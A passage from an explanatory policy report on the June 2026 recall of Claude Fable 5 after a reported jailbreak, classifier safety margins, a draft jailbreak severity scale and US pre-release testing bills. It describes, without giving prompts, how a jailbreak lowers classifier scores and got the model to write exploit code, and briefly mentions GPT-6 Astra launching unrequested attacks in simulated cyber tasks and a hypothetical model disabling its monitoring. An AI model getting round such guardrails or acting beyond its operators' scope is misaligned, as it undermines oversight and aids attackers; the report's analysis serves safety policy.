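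Sample size is hardly a problem at rates like these, because 100 independent runs are enough to measure a rate near 29 percent to within about nine percentage points. But no law sets a pass mark for unrequested attacks in a simulation or specifies whether the classifiers should be on, although China publishes numerical pass marks for generative AI. A regulator could therefore tell from AISI's result that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether Astra had failed.

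## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it to the public. Researchers had reported a jailbreak, and officials and the company disagreed about how serious it was. No agreed standard specified how well Fable 5's guardrails had to work, so neither side could show that the model had passed or failed.

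### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong guardrails against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Those partners had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. That model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic had kept it from the public.

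Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

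On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived shortly after 5 p.m., required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone. Anthropic called the government's action a recall, although legally it was a licence requirement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the action as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier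 model.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the reported behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In his final letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity.

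### The administration's reasons

Cyber Security News reported that Lutnick's June 12 letter relied on a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain or use a technology. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Officials gave most of the explanations afterwards, often anonymously.

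The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. He said the administration wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) and Tom's Hardware both describe his account.

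Other officials described a much more serious failure. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that was true, there was a strong case for acting quickly, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Officials had some reason to trust the report, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model failed.

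Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that White House officials said they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any such threat. Albergotti's source said the suspected Chinese access was one reason for the June 12 order, but an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak.

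Concern about Chinese access explains the order better than the jailbreak does. The order covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable 5's full guardrails. It also restricted users by nationality, although an American can misuse a jailbroken model too. The department allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, but only for organizations it had approved. If the main worry was Chinese access, even perfect results on a guardrail test might not have prevented the order.

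Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

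### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic responded on the evening of June 12 with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the government had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. In its later tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

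People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. They said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release. An administration official countered that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had indeed said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, but the same complaint would apply to any other frontier developer.

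Anthropic's broadest objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That depends on what officials were demanding. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no current model has. That demand would have stopped every release. But Sacks asked only for a fix for one jailbreak, and the department eventually accepted a fix that left others possible. Developers could accept a duty to fix each reported jailbreak within a reasonable time, though probably not within 90 minutes.

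The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what Amazon demonstrated, but it is less informative about what else the technique could do. If a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to find an easy vulnerability, a weaker model's success on the same task does not show whether the jailbreak would also work on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, while the officials cited by Fox Business said it exposed all of them. Testers could have checked by trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do, but the comparisons in *Redeploying Fable 5* cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

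### A requirement that could have settled the dispute

Anthropic's defence relied on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. It said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had attacked Fable 5's guardrails for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal one. But many jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, and nobody had specified how many tasks a technique must unlock before it counts as universal. A written requirement could have done so, for example like this, with invented details in italics:

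> When someone reports a technique for bypassing a model's cyber guardrails, *CAISI* shall try it within *72 hours* on *100 tasks* from *a secret list*. The list shall contain only tasks that the model can complete with its guardrails off and that *no other widely available model* can complete. If the technique works on *more than five* tasks, the developer shall withdraw the model until it passes a repeat of the test. Otherwise, the developer shall have *30 days* to block the technique.

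Testing Amazon's technique on these tasks would have given both sides a result by Monday evening, June 15. If Anthropic was right about the technique, it would have worked on few or none of them, and Fable 5 would have stayed on the market during the repair. If the officials were right, it would have worked on most of them, and Anthropic would have had little left to dispute. Instead, Anthropic's technical staff spent that Monday meeting officials at the Commerce Department, and Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

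Under such a rule, the government would have to prepare the tasks before the first report arrived and replace them as rival models improved. The rule would also have to say how far testers may adapt the technique to each task, because a technique that fails when copied exactly might succeed when a skilled attacker adapts it. Three days is a long time to leave a model online if a jailbreak does unlock everything, so the law could let officials suspend the model during the test, as long as the suspension ended automatically if the model passed.

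A requirement about Chinese access would be much easier to write. If the rule were "The developer shall give the model only to organizations on list A", an inspector could check compliance against the company's customer records, without sampling or statistics. Lutnick's June 26 letter, which had a list of approved organizations attached, worked roughly this way. But the rule would make no sense for a model meant for the general public, which has to rely on its guardrails.

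The department did not publish a standard for Anthropic to meet. The June 2 executive order on AI only set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with the government before release. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect resistance was impossible, the solution might be to fix attitudes so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". After the partial return of Mythos 5, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Lutnick's letter mentioned "significant progress" and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place.

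Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urges the department to publish what threat it saw, what a company must do to remove it and whether other models might have the same problem. At the hearing, Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that no rule anticipated and avoid telling adversaries which failures they tolerate. But other developers learn little from a private letter about what they have to fix. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

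### What "over 99 percent" measures

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company does not say how many times it tried the technique or how much it varied the wording. Without those details, outsiders cannot calculate a confidence limit or judge whether the result would hold for a slightly different version of the technique.

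The figure also doesn't directly measure how well the model resists other techniques. Suppose attackers use 50 techniques equally often and each succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the developer cuts one technique's success rate to 1 percent, the average falls only from 10 to 9.8 percent. Even that overstates the benefit, because attackers who notice the change will switch to the other 49. A developer could fix each jailbreak when it is discovered, report 99 percent every time, and still have a model that is easy to break.

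Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour in the report, so the repair could in principle also stop other techniques that elicit it. Regulators could check this by having a separate team look for new techniques and report how often they succeed. This would test the repair better than repeating a technique the classifier had already learned to recognize.

But if Anthropic's account is right, blocking this behaviour did little for security. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's guardrails intervene, the user may get much the same answer. If the officials were right that the technique gave access to much more than Amazon's examples, the new classifier was far more valuable, but how valuable depends on how often it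 stops the harder tasks.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the guardrails whose failure had prompted the order. But the phrase gives no measurable standard that a legislator could write into a rule.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate for these false positives. The officials wanted the jailbreak fixed and set no public limit on how many harmless requests Anthropic could block to fix it. A company whose main product is offline has a strong incentive to accept many false positives to get it back online.

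### How the safety margin works

Fable 5's guardrails were already unusually strict when Amazon tested them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, written in the week of the launch, describes its filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

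To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless coding requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 30 | 0.5 percent | 6 percent |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches another 3% of harmful requests and blocks about another 1% of harmless ones. Lowering it from 50 to 30 catches only another 1.5% of harmful requests but blocks another 5% of harmless ones. Since harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, the number of wrongly blocked users grows quickly.

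The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 20 points. With a threshold of 70, a request for a working attack that would normally score 85 now scores 65 and gets through. With a threshold of 50, the classifier still blocks it, and the jailbreak lets through only requests that would normally score between 50 and 70, most of which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and says all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were of this kind.

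A rule that counts jailbreaks would penalise a wide margin, because the more harmless behaviour a classifier blocks, the more researchers can unblock and report as a bypass. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 find simple vulnerabilities, as it says other public models do, most of Amazon's report would not have described a bypass. A developer facing recall over any jailbreak could protect itself by blocking less. To avoid rewarding this, a rule would have to count harmful results rather than bypasses.

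To do that, the rule would need to define which results are harmful. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
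| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Generally allow, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

The list casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that Amazon's jailbreak was minor. It classes finding vulnerabilities that weaker models can also find as low-risk, but writing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for simple ones. The code Amazon obtained demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, so it seems to be something Fable 5 was supposed to block. Anthropic can reasonably reply that code any model can write is not dangerous. Still, the case is a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide which category an output belongs in.

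Developers can also change the margin after a test. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggers on far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. This may well be an improvement, but any failure rate measured at launch applies only to the old setting, so a rule would have to require testers to record the threshold with the result.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

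To address the lack of a standard, Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would grade jailbreaks in a similar way to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists already use to grade software flaws. In the early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

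| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
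| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another one.

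Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a very widely used logging program. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and Anthropic gives the jailbreak a severe score. Today the same jailbreak producing the same answer would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the answer.

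Anthropic would presumably put Amazon's technique at level 0, since the company says weaker models could do everything in the report. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would score it high on both capability gain and breadth, and might put it at level 3 or 4. By using the scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which testers can measure. But the draft does not name an independent assessor, and an official who accepted a calculated level of 0 could still try to raise it by arguing that the calculation underestimated the danger.

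The scale has a more basic gap as a compliance standard, because it grades a jailbreak after somebody has found one and sets no threshold for releasing or recalling a model. Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks. That is a reasonable emergency procedure, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what happens before a jailbreak is confirmed.

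A legislator could build a release test from the scale by requiring that a set number of specialists, each with a set number of hours, find no jailbreak at level 3 or above. But hired testers keep their findings confidential before release, so any jailbreak they discover would score zero on the discoverability axis and could receive too low a level. If someone posted the same technique online a week after launch, its score would rise even though the model had not changed. The legislator would do better to leave discoverability out of the test or assume that every technique will eventually become public.

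The moving baseline for capability gain is harder to fix. Once one company has released a model that can find a certain kind of vulnerability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a rival's model adds little to what attackers can already do, so it gets a lower score. The first company to release a dangerous capability would therefore be graded more strictly than later ones, which could pass with weaker guardrails. A law could prevent this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date, but after a few years it would require companies to withdraw models for helping with things that free programs could already do.

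## US federal orders and bills on testing before release

When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, its policy on testing frontier models was ten days old. The policy was voluntary and set no public pass mark. Members of Congress have proposed stricter schemes, some of which would require developers to show a model to government testers before releasing it to the public. Most of these proposals would let an agency, a private verifier or the developer set the pass mark.

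### Voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

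Government testers can have a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to those partners, and public release may come later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that provided the model for only a few hours would also be taking part. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

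Crossing the threshold only puts a model in the covered category, and its developer may still release it, so no model can fail this test. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't limit what officials can do under other authority. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 under export-control rules, which the order did not change. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including classified benchmarks and a pre-release review window. A later president or Congress could make the same process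 compulsory without designing a new one.

Two other voluntary arrangements exist alongside the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI could test the models and give feedback but could not stop a release. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on September 29, 2026. An auditor could easily check whether a company has such a committee, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

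### Bills that would give government testers access

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September of that year. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

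The department's testers would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", using attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and would give the developer a formal report. However, the ban on release would apply only to developers that don't take part, whatever the testers find. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model tries to disable its monitoring in half of all runs, and release the model the next day.

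Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme mainly to collect evidence. Within 360 days of enactment the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including standards for certification and licensing, and the programme would end after seven years. This order seems sensible, because legislators can hardly set a maximum failure rate before anyone has measured typical rates. The bill's weak point is that it does not define "participate", so an official could hold up a release for months by repeatedly asking for more data. The bill gives the developer no way to appeal.

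Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) on July 21, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies that run critical infrastructure could try the model on their own systems in an NSA test environment. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from inside and outside government, would decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to bring a model under the bill.

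Warner's office (2026) describes the test environment as mandatory, but developers would not have to act on the results. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, lists questions the bill leaves open: what happens if the NSA has not finished after 21 days, how a company can dispute the results, and what part the company would play in a classified review. A developer that withheld access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before the government could take the developer to court. After that, the developer would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance, so the total fine would depend partly on how quickly the NSA wrote its guidance.

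Three weeks is plenty for automated tests but short for tests by human attackers. Ten specialists who each need 200 hours would take five weeks, working 40 hours a week.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

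A model would pass once its developer had done what the NSA recommended, so the wording of the recommendations would matter. A company could tell when it had met a requirement to "reduce the failure rate on these 400 requests to below 1 percent", but not one to "strengthen refusals on biology". If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but an overworked NSA would clear the most complicated models by default.

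### Private verifiers and emergency orders

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would rely mainly on private verifiers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed verifier every six months to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. Government testing would stay voluntary.

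Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers this the best federal framework proposed so far, but he opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he also notes that it was unclear what would happen if a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer might only have to hire the verifier and open its records.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part as a bill, H.R. 9925, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate.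 Two verifiers could therefore hold the same model to different standards, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which should discourage leniency somewhat. But the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct.

The bill would not require a verifier to approve a model before its release. Reports would be due at least every six months, and a developer can release several models in that time. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The bill would penalize a developer that does not respond, but it has no clear penalty for one that responds and then does little.

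The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

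In September, Senate leaders were discussing a broader power to block models, in talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the talks, based on a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

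| Proposal | Who tests | Hazards | What counts as failing | Who can block release | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Cyberattacks | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, deception, harm to civil liberties and labour markets | Not taking part | Nobody, once the developer takes part | None stated |
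| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | Threats to national security, the economy, public health or safety | Not giving access | Nobody | Only against having to register the model |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Not carrying out recommendations | NSA, in effect | None in MeriTalk's account |
| Great American AI Act draft | Private verifiers | Catastrophic risks | Inadequate safeguards, in the verifier's judgement | No clear power | Not clear |
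| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Risks that outweigh benefits | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | Hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Catastrophic risks | The government judges the model unsafe | Federal government | Federal court |

### Which words a test could settle

Inspectors could use records to check the procedural requirements in these bills, such as whether the NSA received the weights 21 days before release. The terms that describe the danger are much harder to test.

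| Operative words | Bill | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" | AI Risk Evaluation Act | A set of tasks and a maximum rate |
| "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Years of data from after the release |
| "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance | Secure AI Development Act | A limit on the time and money spent on modification |
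| "serious risk to national security" | Secure AI Development Act | A list of dangerous tasks from the Risk Board |
| "assistance that is not publicly available" | FRONTIER Act | A date and a list of sources for comparison |
| benefits that "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk" | FRONTIER Act | Estimates of the benefits and of the chance of a catastrophe |

Testers already measure some of what Hawley and Blumenthal call loss of control. Their definition includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber tasks. Under the bill, the Energy Department would record how often a model does this and report the rate to the developer. To turn that rate into a pass mark, Congress would only have to set a maximum and specify the test conditions. The definition is very broad, since a chatbot that writes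 120 words when asked for 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions.

Warner's phrase "serious risk" instead determines which models the NSA gets to see. The Risk Board would develop evaluations to decide which capabilities count as "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. These could be quite precise. For example, the Board might decide that a model is covered if it can break into 20 of 50 test networks without help. But until the Board publishes something like this, a developer has to judge whether its model is covered, and a wrong guess could cost it $100,000 a day.

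The FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining an acceptable level of safety, but its definition is the hardest to test. Under the act, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier multiplies probability by cost, the model is acceptable as long as the chance of a catastrophe is below 10 percent. A model with twice the benefits could have twice the risk. If a cheap filter would cut the chance from 5 percent to half a percent, the developer wouldn't need to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

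A better definition would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the risk it removes. Even then, no test could measure the probability of a catastrophe. Three thousand refusals can show that a guardrail rarely fails on a certain kind of request, but the chance that 50 people die also depends on how many users want to kill, how competent they are and what else stops them.

The bill's treatment of public information is more promising, but inconsistent. The bill excludes information that is available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives it. This would avoid the moving baseline of Anthropic's jailbreak scale. But the bill's definition of weapons assistance covers only help that is "not publicly available", without the same exception for rival models, so a developer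 could argue that help available from a rival's chatbot falls outside the definition.

### Arguments for and against open wording

The main argument for leaving these terms open is that an agency can revise its tests faster than Congress can revise a law. Warner's Board, for instance, would periodically reassess its evaluations. Numbers in a statute tend to be harder to change. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could change the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the same threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing power.

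Bullock wants federal agencies, which have decades of experience writing detailed technical rules, to start building up their knowledge of AI before a crisis. An Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no agency spells out what that means. Bullock expects the auditors, whom the AI companies pay, to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording for its annual compliance audits, though it lets the Commerce Department make rules for the licensed verifiers.

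Another reason for vague laws is that developers can train their models on published test questions. But officials can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark, which gives developers a clear target.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the hazard is classified. A public rule that models must not explain a particular weakness in the power grid would show attackers where to look. Gottheimer argues, according to MeriTalk, that outside testing organizations cannot replace government reviewers because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. This justifies having the NSA run some of the tests, but not keeping a developer from learning why its model failed, because the government could clear a few of the company's employees to see the results. Warner's bill provides for clearances for Board members but not for developers.

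The case against open wording rests largely on what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic could not have known what would trigger the order, and Bullock complains that the company got "no due process". In an August 4 letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators criticized the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's bill would leave the standard to a Board that could meet in private to discuss classified or proprietary information. Still, the Board would have to give public notice of its meetings and keep minutes, so its process would be more open than the one Anthropic got in June.

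The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic a written explanation, a hearing and a list of conditions for lifting the order. The act might not have restored access to Fable 5 any sooner, because the model was offline for 19 days and the department would have had 30 days to decide after a request for a hearing. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, and the department would have had to answer within 14 days.

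Officials could also avoid some of these protections. The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis, even for the president, for restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might still use export controls to restrict a model for another reason, such as Chinese access to it. The secretary could also skip the technical assessment before making a final finding if the department had not published methods for one. A secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a good reason not to publish any. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods before it can issue a final order.

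*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would have agencies publish hazard levels with matching safeguards. Laboratories that handle germs already use four biosafety levels, with safeguards that range from hand-washing to sealed suits. An agency might assign one level to AI models that save a trained biologist some time, and a higher level to models that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Models at the lower level might need only a safety classifier, while those at the higher level might be restricted to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

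Published levels would give companies the notice that Anthropic lacked, and an agency could revise them without waiting for Congress. Developers could start building the safeguards while still training a model. But the agency would need a capability test to assign each model to a level and a standard for how well the safeguards must work. A rule that only requires a classifier at Level 3 would be easy to check, but a bad classifier would satisfy it. Requiring that the classifier miss no more than one dangerous request in 1,000 would set a pass mark, but the rule would still need the other elements of a testable requirement.

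### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. In June 2026, the tracking site wtfvote.us listed the AI Risk Evaluation Act's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. King & Spalding thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass Warner's bills in their current form before the end of the session. The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in mid-November.

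The Great American AI Act never got beyond a draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and its sponsors carried only part of it over into the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

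The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

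## Testing regimes proposed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

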